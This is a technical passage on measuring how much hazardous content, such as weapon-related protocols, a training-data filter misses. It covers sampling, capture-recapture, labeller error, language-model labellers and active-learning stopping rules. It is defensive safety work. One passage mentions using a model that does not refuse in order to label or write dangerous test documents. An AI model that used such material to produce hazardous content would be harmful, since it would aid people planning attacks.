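The published savings are mostly for common outcomes. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines, compared with 742 for the best competing method, but 55% of the headlines were misinformation. A developer must also keep the human sample separate from any labels used to tune the model. In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), fitting the model to the same small labelled sample cut the coverage of 95% intervals to about 58%.

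For a training filter, it is better to have people check every document that the model flags. In the example, this takes 1,090 labels and confirms 90 targets, which scales up to about 34,000 misses in the null set that the model would flag, with an upper limit of 40,000. The model's false alarms no longer matter, but the number of targets it failed to flag is still unknown. If people also read 5,000 of the unflagged documents and find no targets, the null set could still contain as many as 225,000 targets that the model would not flag. The model has in effect divided the null set into two strata, and most of the uncertainty again comes from the huge one with few targets.

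The developer could close most of this gap by assuming that the model recognises at least half of the targets that the filter missed. At most 80,000 targets would then remain. For a filter that caught 3.9 million targets, this would mean a recall of at least 98%, compared with about 94% without the assumption. The certificate would have to state the assumption, and a reader who suspects that the model and the filter miss the same documents should disregard the higher figure.

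### Planted documents

When targets are rare, a developer can add known target documents to the corpus and count how many the filter removes. If the filter removes all of a random set of 299 planted documents, its recall on documents like these is at least 99%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to real targets only if they are as easy to detect as the planted ones, which the test cannot confirm. Similarly, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's stress-test certificates cover only the ways of altering documents that the auditor has declared in advance.

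Plants that come from the same source, like the rewritten papers in O'Brien and colleagues' test set, provide less evidence than the same number of independent plants. For this reason, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), which inserted errors into scientific papers to test automated reviewers, treated each paper as the unit when computing intervals. If 300 plants are rewrites of 30 texts, and the filter always catches or misses all the rewrites of a text together, a perfect score supports a recall of only 90.5%.

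Plants are most useful for finding specific weaknesses. A developer could plant protocols in Portuguese, badly scanned pages, forum posts in everyday language and single dangerous passages in long harmless documents. If the filter removes 95% of the English protocols and 40% of the Portuguese ones, the developer has found a serious gap using a few hundred documents. The developer should add the plants at the start of data processing, so that they also reveal faults such as a batch of files that never reached the classifier, and must remove any that survive before training.

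### Overlap between detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many of a later catch have marks. To apply this method, called capture-recapture, to a filter, the developer runs another detector over the whole corpus and has people confirm the finds. If the filter catches a targets, the other detector catches b, and both catch c of the same ones, then

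total targets = a × b / c

and the filter's estimated recall is c / b, the share of the other detector's finds that the filter also caught. This assumes that the detectors are independent, meaning that a target that one of them misses is no harder than average for the other to find.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 targets. The filter catches 80% of those it can recognise, and the other detector catches 70%. In the right-hand column, 400 are in plain language that neither can recognise.

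| | Independent detectors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| True number of targets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the filter | 800 | 480 |
| Caught by the other detector | 700 | 420 |
| Caught by both | 560 | 336 |
| Estimated number of targets | 1,000 | 600 |
| Estimated recall of the filter | 80% | 80% |
| True recall of the filter | 80% | 48% |

The estimated recall is the same in both cases because none of the counts include the 400 undetectable documents. A larger corpus would not help, and neither would more detectors if they all rely on technical vocabulary.

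Real detectors often share blind spots. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) recounts how Steve Lawrence and C. Lee Giles used the overlap between six search engines in 1998 to estimate the size of the web. Lawrence and Giles called their figure a lower bound because search engines tend to find the same pages. A 2004 reanalysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find than others gave an estimate about two and a half times as large. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) compares a keyword search that flagged 49 markets with a semantic search that flagged 56, with 30 markets flagged by both. It estimates a total of 91 but treats this figure only as a diagnostic, because the searches were probably not independent.

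Chao's estimator makes some allowance for documents that are harder to find. It uses several detectors and counts the targets that exactly one of them found (f1) and that exactly two found (f2). The estimated number that all of them missed is

f1² / (2 × f2)

Chao's estimator relies on the idea that if most of the known targets were found only once, many more have probably not been found at all. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) tested it with five classifiers on 2,481 scientific papers, of which 120 were relevant. After 500 papers, the classifiers had found 92 relevant ones, 40 by only one classifier and 33 by exactly two. From these counts, the estimator gives 24 still missing and a total of 116, four fewer than the actual number.

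That is a good result, but Bron and colleagues note that the estimate is a lower bound when some documents are harder to find than others. Underestimating the number of targets makes recall look too high. If the collection had contained another 100 relevant papers that all five classifiers ranked near the bottom, the counts would have been the same and the estimate would still have been 116.

Adding a different kind of detector can expose such a gap. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 records. A different language model later kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and judged that two should have gone forward for a full check, but they did not verify the other 196.

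Overlap does give a firm upper bound on recall, even if the detectors aren't independent. Every confirmed target that another detector finds in the null set is one the filter missed. In the blind-spot example, the other detector found 84 such targets, so the filter's recall can't be above 480 / 564, or 85%. The developer can therefore reject a claim of 95%, but can't tell from the overlap that the true recall is 48%.

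## Labelling the sample correctly

A recall certificate is only as reliable as its reference labels, because the confidence bound doesn't account for labelling errors. Errors that seem small can change the measured recall by 20 percentage points or more.

### How much expert reviewers disagree

Researchers often describe disagreement by the overlap between two reviewers, which is the number of documents that both mark as relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marks. If each marks 100 documents and 50 of these are the same, the overlap is 50 / 150, or 0.33. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, give these figures from several studies:

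| Reviewers compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| The original review for a US Justice Department inquiry and each of two later teams | 0.16 and 0.16 |
| A primary reviewer and each of two others, all retired analysts | 0.30 and 0.35 |
| Contract lawyers and a subject expert in the Redgrave study | 0.32 |
| A state archivist and the same archivist at a later time | 0.60 to 0.81 |

The first row comes from *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010). The two later teams agreed with the original review on 76% and 72% of the documents. These figures are much higher than the overlap of 0.16 because most of the agreement was about irrelevant documents.

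Grossman and Cormack estimate that a competent reviewer finds at most about 70% of the documents another would call relevant. A filter can still exceed 70% recall, because with a low threshold it can also remove the documents that experts disagree about. In the Redgrave study, the software selected 34,409 of 45,004 documents for contract lawyers to read, including 97% of those the expert considered relevant. The lawyers then rejected about a third of these relevant documents, which reduced recall to 64%.

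Reviewers could disagree because the definition is vague or because they make mistakes. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, studied this using data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme for testing search methods. Law students and contract lawyers labelled documents on seven topics. The competing search teams could appeal against any label, and a senior lawyer decided each appeal. The senior lawyers overturned 28.8% of the "relevant" labels and 2.6% of the "not relevant" ones. That 2.6% represents 1,100 documents, or 22% of all those finally counted as relevant. Error rates in an ordinary collection would probably be lower, because TREC had favoured documents on which the search teams disagreed.

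When Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels, they judged the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and found only about 5% arguable. They had expected most to be matters of opinion. They also asked eleven volunteers, mostly well-known e-discovery lawyers and judges, to identify which of 25 printed letter Ts were taller than they were wide. The answers could be checked with a ruler, but the volunteers scored between 48% and 96%.

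The senior lawyers were fallible too. Grossman, the senior lawyer for one topic, later reread ten documents on which Cormack had disagreed or been unsure. Without seeing the earlier labels, Grossman made the same decision as before on only five.

If most disagreements are mistakes, a careful second look should remove many of them. But the TREC topics were fairly concrete, and one was about fantasy football. In the Redgrave study, a document counted as relevant only if it contained evidence of compliance with, violation of or reckless disregard of federal rules on drug marketing. A definition that depends on how much a text would help someone build a weapon is probably closer to the Redgrave definition, and careful reviewers may still disagree about which texts meet it.

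Researchers who compare search systems can often tolerate disagreement between assessors. According to *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (2025), Ellen Voorhees found that changing the assessors usually left the ranking of systems much the same. However, Carterette and Soboroff found in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* that systematic errors could alter rankings considerably. A stable ranking would not help certify a filter anyway, because a certificate states an absolute recall figure, and labelling errors can make two filters' figures wrong without changing their order.

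### Language models as reviewers

A developer may want a language model to label some or all of the sample. In the Redgrave study, Relativity's generative AI tool found 88% of the documents the expert called relevant, and 29% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The expert's random sample of 1,000 contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 78% to 94%. Cormack and Grossman note that the tool reached 88% only if documents it rated marginal or failed to process count as found.

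Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, tested the same product on 1,600 documents from an earlier legal matter. The product had 89% recall and 85% precision, measured against the original human reviewers' labels. Those reviewers presumably made mistakes, so the figures measure the product's agreement with them rather than its true recall and precision.

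Models can do much worse on other tasks. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a model that checked automated customer transactions had a recall of about 20% and flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. Price is a poor guide to quality. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* reports that the most expensive of nine models tested by the vendor DecoverAI came next to last, though 100 documents are too few to rank models reliably. A developer therefore has to test the labelling model on documents like those in the sample.

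Such a test must include a very large number of harmless documents. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. A labeller that wrongly flagged 3 in 94 harmless documents would flag 12.5 million documents in a null set of 392 million that contained no targets. To show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless documents, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 of them and find no errors.

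### Harmless documents labelled as targets

Suppose a filter has removed 8 million documents, including 1.12 million targets, and kept 392 million. The developer draws 60,000 of the kept documents, all of which are harmless. If the labels are correct, the developer can be 95% confident that at most about 19,600 targets remain and that recall is therefore at least 98.3%.

If the labellers wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless documents, they will report about 60 misses. Each sampled document stands for about 6,500 in the null set, so the developer would estimate that the filter missed 392,000 targets:

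estimated recall = 1,120,000 / (1,120,000 + 392,000) = 74%

Doubling the sample would double the number of harmless documents wrongly counted as misses and leave the recall estimate at 74%. An error rate of 0.1% would also be very good. In the TREC data, the first reviewers wrongly marked about 3.7% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, although that sample was unusually contentious.

False alarms among the removed documents have the opposite effect, because they count as successful catches. At a rate of 0.1%, they would add only about 7,000 to the 1.12 million. But harmless documents that the filter removed often look like targets, so labellers may be wrong about them more often. If labellers wrongly labelled 10% of them as targets, that would add 688,000 false catches, so a developer can't rely on the two kinds of false alarm to cancel out.

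### Targets labelled as harmless

Labellers also overlook real targets. The share of targets that a labeller recognises is the labeller's sensitivity. If it is s_r for removed documents and s_k for kept ones, and R is the true recall, then without false alarms

observed recall = s_r × R / (s_r × R + s_k × (1 − R))

When the two sensitivities are equal they cancel, and the observed recall is right on average even if the labellers overlook half of all targets. The developer merely finds fewer targets and gets a wider interval. The number of targets left in the corpus would still be underestimated, however. For a filter with a true recall of 90%, the formula gives:

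| Sensitivity, removed documents | Sensitivity, kept documents | Observed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 80% | 91.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 20% | 97.7% |

The lower rows are more likely, because a filter tends to miss targets written in everyday language, badly scanned or hidden in long documents, and people also find these harder to recognise. Labellers may also pay less attention after reading thousands of harmless documents in a row. With the sensitivities in the last row, a large enough sample would certify 95% recall for a filter whose true recall is lower.

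### Checking the labels

The check that takes the least work is to have an expert review every apparent miss. In the example with 60 phantom misses, the expert would reread 60 documents instead of 60,000 and could remove nearly all of the phantom misses. But this check can't find targets that the first labellers overlooked. It also creates a bias if the expert applies a stricter standard to the apparent misses than the first labellers applied to the apparent catches, so the expert should also reread a sample of the apparent catches.

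The Redgrave study included a one-sided check of this kind. Keeling's *Results Are In* describes how the expert looked again at 151 documents that the AI tool had flagged but the expert had marked not relevant. This time the expert could see the tool's reasons, and changed ten of the labels to relevant. *Gen AI TAR*, by the legal technology analyst Neil Cameron, points out that the expert's first review had therefore missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Nobody tested whether seeing the tool's reasons would also have led the expert to reject some of the 73 documents first marked relevant, and there was no second expert to judge whether those reasons were right or only persuasive.

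The check could only raise the tool's measured recall, because the tool had flagged all ten documents. Counting them raises recall from 64 out of 73 (88%) to 74 out of 83 (89%). Any relevant documents that both the tool and the expert had missed remained uncounted.

Second reviewers should not see earlier labels or a model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, which drew people towards it. Developers should also count false positives and false negatives separately, because they can offset each other. In the same study, the model made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and left a net error of four percentage points.

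Blind mixing extends this protection to the whole sample. Grossman and Cormack propose a protocol that combines 400 documents marked relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An expert labels them in random order without knowing their group, earlier label or score. They cite evidence that such knowledge influences reviewers whatever their motives, and that document order also influences them. Shuffling a filter's removed and kept documents together serves the same purpose, but the targets it missed may still be harder to recognise than those it removed, so the labeller's sensitivity can still differ between the two groups.

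As another check, two people can label part of the sample independently, with an expert settling their disagreements. As at TREC, the expert then reviews only the disputed documents. The expert would never see a target that both labellers missed, so the developer should also send the expert some documents that both labelled harmless.

The certificate should report how often labellers agree on the double-labelled part of the sample, but this agreement reveals little about their sensitivity to targets among the kept documents. If one kept document in 10,000 is a target, a double-labelled set of 5,000 kept documents has a 61% chance of containing none. Adding known targets to the labelling queue would at least show whether labellers are paying attention.

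Grossman and Cormack also suggest having two equally qualified teams label the same sample, a comparison they say nobody had yet used. One team's labels serve as the truth, and the other team serves as a control. If the filter's recall is at least as high as the control team's, it catches at least as much as a second set of experts would. This is useful when experts disagree a lot, but matching a team that finds 70% of the targets may not be good enough for a safety claim.

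Labellers can also mark documents as borderline, as Grossman and Cormack did when they reread the TREC labels. Suppose a sample contains 200 clear targets, of which the filter removed 198, and 40 borderline documents, of which it removed 30. Recall is 99% if only the clear targets count and 95% if the borderline documents count as targets too. Publishing a bound for each definition would be more informative than forcing every borderline document into one category or the other. If the certificate gives only one bound, the lower one is safer.

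### Correcting for known error rates

The earlier correction for a language model's false alarms and misses also applies to human labellers. Known as the Rogan-Gladen formula and published in 1978, it is:

elusion = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the labeller's sensitivity in the null set, and f is the share of harmless documents the labeller wrongly flags. In the example with 60 phantom misses, the labellers flagged 0.1% of the sample and f was also 0.1%, so the corrected elusion is zero.

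Even a fairly large check doesn't measure f accurately enough. Suppose experts check 10,000 harmless documents and find that the labellers wrongly flagged ten. The 95% interval for f then runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If f is at the lower end, about half of the 392,000 apparent misses could be real, and recall could be as low as 85%, even before allowing for sampling error in the original 60 flags. Rereading those 60 documents would take much less work and give a better answer.

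*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates, and shows how to divide the checking between targets and non-targets to make the interval narrower. In one of its examples, about 200 checked answers give an interval ten percentage points wide. That may be adequate for comparing chatbots, but it is a thousand times as large as an elusion of 1 in 10,000.

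With few checked documents, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* had only three checked negative examples for one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative estimates to zero. A developer who did the same with a null set would report no misses and 100% recall, even though the negative estimate may only mean that the estimate of f was too high. The correction also can't recover missed items when the labeller flags nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* with a batch that had 23 confirmed defects.

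The formula doesn't solve the problem of unequal sensitivities either. Developers can measure sensitivity most easily on removed documents, where targets are common. In the example with sensitivities of 95% and 50%, a developer who used the 95% figure for both groups would still get an observed recall of 94.5%, because the same correction would apply to both groups and cancel out. Measuring the 50% sensitivity requires targets from the null set. At an elusion of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to label about a million documents carefully to find 100 of them.

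Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar problem, where researchers measure a labelling model's error rates on one system's answers and use them to correct the results for another's. Fiedler summarises the labeller's quality as J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of negatives that the labeller gets right. The correction divides by J, so any mismatch in error rates causes a larger error when the labeller is poor. On biology questions, one labelling model had a J of 0.09 for one system's answers and 0.38 for another's. In simulations where the difference in J was large enough, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than one based on the raw labels.

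### Labelling hazardous material

Few people are qualified to judge whether a virology protocol would help someone build a weapon. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave study spent 1,123 hours on their review, or about 30 to 40 documents an hour. At that rate, one expert would need 1,500 to 2,000 hours to review 60,000 documents, which is most of a working year.

A developer could have less specialised staff read everything first and pass any document that might be a target to experts, who would then read a few hundred or a few thousand documents. But the experts would not see targets the first readers missed, and those readers may not recognise a dangerous method described without the usual vocabulary. The experts should therefore also read a random sample of the documents the first readers rejected.

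The definition of harmful content may itself be hazardous, because the criteria and borderline examples that labellers need would also show someone planning an attack which methods matter most. The developer may have to share the definition only with a small group of vetted people, which makes qualified labellers even scarcer and prevents outsiders from checking how the labellers applied it. One compromise is to publish a general definition and let a trusted outside body inspect the full version and relabel part of the sample.

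A language model can ease the shortage of experts, but safety training may make it refuse to assess the most dangerous documents. The developer must send those documents to people, because counting a refusal as "not a target" would hide the filter's worst misses. A developer could also use a model that doesn't refuse. Chen and colleagues used such a model to write their test documents.

The greater danger is that the labelling model misses many of the same targets as the filter, especially if the developer trained the filter on labels from the same model or a similar one. Suppose the labelling model recognises 95% of the targets that the filter caught but only 10% of those the filter missed. A filter with 90% recall would then appear to have 98.8% recall.

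In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 remove non-medical documents from the medical texts they used for testing. This is a reasonable way to clean a test set, but it would also have removed any kind of medical text that the model didn't recognise as medical.

A filter doesn't copy every mistake in its training labels. Cormack and Grossman trained a classifier on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' labels from the Redgrave study, and its overlap with the expert was 0.36, compared with 0.32 for the lawyers. One explanation is that occasional slips average out in training. Errors would not average out if they came from a consistent misunderstanding of the definition or from a subject that the labelling model doesn't recognise.

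Using a model from a different company may help, but companies train their models on much of the same web text. It is safer to use the model to search for misses and to base the certified bound on a random sample that people label without seeing the model's answers.

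## Searching for missed material with continuous active learning

If the labelled sample shows that a filter missed too much, the developer needs many more examples of the missed material to train the filter on. Random sampling finds them slowly when targets are rare. Continuous active learning (CAL), a form of one-phase review, is usually much faster because reviewers read the top-ranked documents first.

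As with any second detector, the misses that continuous active learning finds can show that a filter's recall is too low, but not that it is high enough. The search may stop finding new misses while its classifier still gives low scores to an entire type of harmful content.

### The loop

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, describe a version called AutoTAR, which needs no tuning for a particular subject or collection. On a filter's null set it would work like this:

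1. Seed: the developer finds one target document, or writes a short description of the target and treats it as a document.
2. Train: the software adds 100 random documents, temporarily labelled as harmless, and trains a classifier on everything labelled so far.
3. Rank: the classifier scores every unread document.
4. Review: people read and label the top-ranked batch, which at first is a single document.
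5. Retrain: the software drops the 100 temporary labels, adds the reviewers' labels, makes the next batch about a tenth larger and returns to step 2.
6. Repeat: the loop continues until someone decides that the reviewers have found enough.

The random documents give the classifier examples of ordinary text that nobody has to read. When targets are rare, few or none of the 100 will be targets, and the software draws a new set each round, so a set that happens to include targets does no lasting harm. Small early batches let the software retrain the classifier after every few answers while it is least accurate. Growing the batches limits how often the software has to score the whole collection. After 42 rounds, reviewers have read about 2,600 documents and the batch size has reached 250.

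### The gain curve

A gain curve plots the number of targets found against the number of documents reviewed. In this invented example, a null set of 100,000 documents contains 400 targets.

| Documents reviewed | Targets found | Share of targets since the previous row | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 340 | 18% | 85% |
| 2,000 | 380 | 4% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 392 | 1.2% | 98% |
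| 4,000 | 396 | 0.4% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 398 | 0.2% | 99.5% |

The curve rises steeply and then flattens. At first reviewers read two documents for each target they find, and by the end they read 500. A random sample of 5,000 documents would have contained only about 20 targets. The reviewers don't know that there are 400 targets, so they don't have the last column and have to decide when to stop using only the other three columns.

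### How well the loop has worked

Researchers usually test CAL on collections that people have already labelled, so that the software can look up each label. Cormack and Grossman, who developed CAL, tested a version called AutoTAR on four legal topics from TREC's 2009 tests. It started from a document found by keyword search and reached 75% recall after 2,400 to 8,300 documents, about 1,000 fewer per topic than their earlier version of CAL. That earlier version generally did better than older, two-phase methods.

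They repeated the comparison on 103 subjects in about 804,000 Reuters news articles, with similar results. They also tried an ordinary classifier trained once on 23,149 labelled articles, which is closer to how developers build filters. For most subjects, AutoTAR found more relevant articles for the same amount of reading, even when they didn't count the work of labelling the 23,149 training articles.

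On 50 topics from an older TREC task, AutoTAR usually needed less reading than a team of skilled searchers to reach the same recall. But on a few topics with very few relevant documents, the loop failed to get started and AutoTAR missed the documents that the searchers found. Cormack and Grossman point out that a user would notice such a failure immediately, because the loop finds almost nothing.

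TREC then ran the Total Recall track, a separate competition for searches that have to find everything, in 2015 and 2016 (*TREC Total Recall Corpora*, 2017). Participants learned whether each document was relevant as soon as they submitted it. According to the *Proceedings* published by NIST, the US standards agency behind TREC, Cormack and Grossman helped coordinate the 2015 track and built the automatic CAL system that participants received as a baseline.

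One of the track's collections contains 290,099 emails from Jeb Bush's time as governor of Florida, with 34 topics such as bottled water and the voting rights of felons. In *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023) used a CAL ranking of these emails and found nearly every relevant one after reading an average of 3% to 6% of the collection, depending on the stopping rule.

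Other collections are harder, especially near the end. Results in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (Bin-Hezam and Stevenson, 2025) imply how far down an AutoTAR ranking reviewers would have to read if they knew exactly when to stop. The averages below are approximate because the researchers counted in steps of 1% of each collection.

| Collection | Topics | Reading needed for 90% recall | Reading needed for 100% recall |
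|---|---|---|---|
| Jeb Bush's emails | 34 | 1.2% | 5% |
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 2 | 4.5% | 33% |
| Reuters news | 45 | 2.2% | 26% |
| Medical studies (2017 set) | 30 | 6% | 13% |

Finding everything took between two and twelve times as much reading as finding 90%. CAL therefore saves the least reading for developers who want very high recall, such as 99%.

Bron and colleagues tested AutoTAR on 94 sets of scientific papers, most with a few thousand papers each. On average, it had to go through 22% of a set to reach 95% recall and 42% to find every relevant paper. On one set, it had to go through about 85% to reach 95% recall.

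A language model can do the reviewing in step 4, which makes much longer searches practical. But language models miss some targets. When the model rejects a target, the classifier learns to rank similar documents lower, so they may never reach a reviewer. The developer can reduce this risk by having people check some of the documents that the classifier ranked highly but the language model rejected. The experiments above relied on existing labels, so they don't show how large this effect is.

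### Simple rules for stopping

Lewis and colleagues distinguish heuristic stopping rules from those with a statistical guarantee, which depend on random sampling. Heuristics use only the labels that the loop produces anyway. Applied to the invented gain curve, the common ones give these results:

- Batch precision: stop when at most 20 of the latest 200 documents are targets. Reviewers would stop at around 1,000 documents, with about 85% recall. The reasoning is economic, since a batch with a share x of targets costs about 1/x documents per target.
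- The 2399 rule: stop after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every target found. This gives about 2,870 documents. The number comes from an old sample-size calculation that e-discovery practitioners kept using for other purposes.
- The knee method: find the bend in the curve and stop when the slope before it is at least six times the slope after it. Using only the points in the table, the ratio is 5.7 at 2,000 documents and 12.8 at 3,000, so reviewers stop at 3,000. The method requires at least 1,000 documents and a much steeper drop if reviewers have found fewer than 150 targets.
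- The budget method: stop when the slope ratio is at least six and reviewers have read at least 10 × (collection size) / (targets found) documents, or when they have read three-quarters of the collection. At 3,000 documents the minimum is 2,551, so this method also stops there.

Yang and colleagues tested such rules in 450 simulated searches of Reuters articles, covering 45 categories. The first column of figures below gives the typical error (root mean square) when the goal was 90% recall. Bron and colleagues ran 2,820 searches of scientific papers, and the other columns give the share of those searches that reached 95% recall and the average share of papers read.

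| Rule | Typical error, 90% goal | Searches reaching 95% | Papers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch precision | 63 points | not tested | not tested |
| Batch precision, with three more rounds | 42 points | not tested | not tested |
| 2399 rule | 30 points | 95% | 68% |
| Knee | 17 points | 93% | 82% |
| Budget | 14 points | 76% | 35% |
| 200 harmless documents in a row | not tested | 89% | 41% |
| Half of the collection | not tested | 95% | 53% |

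A search can overshoot a 90% goal by at most ten points, so the larger errors mean many searches ended far too early. Batch precision did worst, probably because a single poor batch can end the search early. The knee and budget methods did better, although Cormack and Grossman designed both for a goal of only 70%.

The knee method's 93% success rate overstates how reliable its stopping decisions are. The method ended the review early in only 34% of the searches. In the rest, reviewers read everything and so reached 100% recall automatically. All the failures therefore came from that 34%, so about one in five of the early stops was wrong. Bron and colleagues suspect that the method works poorly on collections with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Reading half of each collection reached 95% recall more often and required less reading.

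### Estimating how many targets remain

Other rules try to estimate the number of targets still unread. Yang and colleagues' Quant rule adds up the classifier's probabilities:

estimated recall = sum of probabilities for reviewed documents / sum of probabilities for all documents

The reviewers already know how many targets they have found, but the recall estimate worked better when it used the classifier's probabilities for both reviewed and unreviewed material, because some of the classifier's errors then cancel. Quant stops the review when estimated recall reaches the goal. QuantCI, a more cautious version, waits until the lower end of an approximate 95% interval reaches the goal.

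With a goal of 90% recall, Quant's typical error was 22 percentage points and QuantCI's was 14. Quant tended to stop too early on difficult categories, where the classifier gave most of the remaining targets low probabilities. In Bron and colleagues' tests, which had a goal of 95%, Quant stopped too late. It always reached the goal, but only after 82% of the papers had been read, and QuantCI never stopped.

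Stevenson and Bin-Hezam fit a curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear as reviewers move down the ranking. They treat the appearances as a Poisson process, a standard model of random events, with a rate that falls as the search goes on. They extend the curve to the end of the ranking to estimate how many relevant documents remain, and stop the search when the reviewers have probably found the required share.

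Bin-Hezam and Stevenson instead train a small neural network to decide when to stop the search. They divide each ranking into 100 batches. After each batch, they give the network the share of relevant documents in each batch so far, a classifier's estimates for the remaining batches, and the recall goal. They train it on fully labelled collections, with a reward that grows until the search reaches the goal and shrinks afterwards.

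The table shows how often each method reached a goal of 90% recall and, in brackets, the average share of documents read. The curve-fitting column is for a hyperbolic curve, the researchers' main choice.

| Collection | Curve fitting | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical studies, 2017 | 90% (15%) | 77% (7%) |
| Medical studies, 2018 | 83% (14%) | 70% (7%) |
| Medical studies, 2019 | 97% (21%) | 70% (6%) |
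| Jeb Bush's emails | 100% (4%) | 94% (1%) |
| Enron emails | 1 of 2 topics (4%) | 1 of 2 topics (5%) |
| Reuters news | not tested | 64% (2%) |

The learned policy generally required less reading but missed the goal more often. Changing the reward to penalise early stopping raised its success rate to between 82% and 97% on the collections with more than two topics, but required more reading. A developer would have trouble training such a policy, because training requires collections in which someone has already found all the targets. The researchers trained theirs on other topics from the same or similar collections.

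Curve fitting did much worse on poor rankings. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam also applied it to rankings that many systems produced for the 2017 medical studies, and the success rate fell to an average of 35%. A more cautious curve reached the goal 84% of the time, but it required reading 69% of the documents. These results are especially relevant to a filter's null set, the documents that a classifier has already scored as harmless. The classifier ranked any targets there badly, and a new classifier of the same type may do little better.

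The method also has a confidence setting, but it isn't the kind of confidence level a certificate needs, because lowering it from 80% to 20% reduced the success rate on the 2017 medical studies only from 90% to 87%.

### Stopping when more evidence isn't worth its cost

Two papers from June 2026 replace the recall goal with a stopping rule based on whether further reading could change a decision. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) applies this to reviews of whether a medical test is accurate enough to use, for example whether it detects at least 75% of cases. The reviewer updates an estimate of the test's accuracy and its 95% margin of error with each relevant study, and stops reading when the estimate differs from the threshold by more than the margin of error.

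In a test on 135 questions, the decision at the stopping point matched the decision from all the available studies 92.6% of the time for the detection rate and 97% for the false alarm rate. By that point, reviewers had found only 42% and 31% of the relevant studies, respectively.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, add the cost of reading. In one of their examples, someone has to decide whether to file a patent application, and a single earlier document describing the invention would settle the matter. Reading continues as long as

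ρ × V > c

where ρ is the chance that the next document provides decisive evidence, c is the cost of reading it and V is the expected value of perfect information, meaning how much better the decision would be on average if the truth were known. If b is the current probability that such a document exists,

V = the smaller of b × D₁ and (1 − b) × D₀

where D₁ is the difference in value between the right and wrong decisions if the document exists, and D₀ is the difference if it doesn't. Suppose b is 20% and both differences are $100,000. Then V is $20,000. If the next document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive, reading it is worth at most $20. Finding a decisive document makes b equal to 1 and V equal to zero, so the search ends.

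In a test with 1,000 patent applications, half of them invalid, the simplest version of this rule read an average of 3.4 documents and found only 8% of the relevant ones. It still made the right decision 89% of the time when it required strong evidence to advise against filing. A rule designed to guarantee recall read 2,148 documents on average and was always right, but the extra accuracy wasn't worth the assumed price of reading. On medical questions, when weak evidence was enough to act on, simply reading 100 documents worked better than these rules. All these tests used fixed rankings, so they don't show how the rules would perform in a CAL loop.

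Filtering training data is a different kind of decision because finding one dangerous document doesn't make the others redundant. A developer could still compare the cost of finding another target with the harm of leaving it in the corpus. If reviewers find one target per 5,000 documents and each label costs $1, the next target costs about $5,000. But nobody knows what removing it is worth. The calculation also relies on an estimate of ρ, which will be close to zero for any kind of target that the classifier doesn't recognise.

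The approach is more useful for deciding whether to reject a filter. If a filter caught 10,000 targets and must have 95% recall, reviewers can stop as soon as they have confirmed 527 misses, because nothing they find afterwards can bring its recall back to 95%.

### When the curve flattens too early

Suppose the null set in the gain-curve example contains another 300 targets, all forum posts in everyday language, and the seed was a laboratory protocol. The classifier learns the vocabulary of protocols and finds more protocols. The forum posts share most of their words with harmless posts, so they stay near the bottom of the ranking. The gain curve is unchanged, and the knee and budget methods still stop at 3,000 documents. But the reviewers have found only 392 of 700 targets, so recall is 56% instead of 98%.

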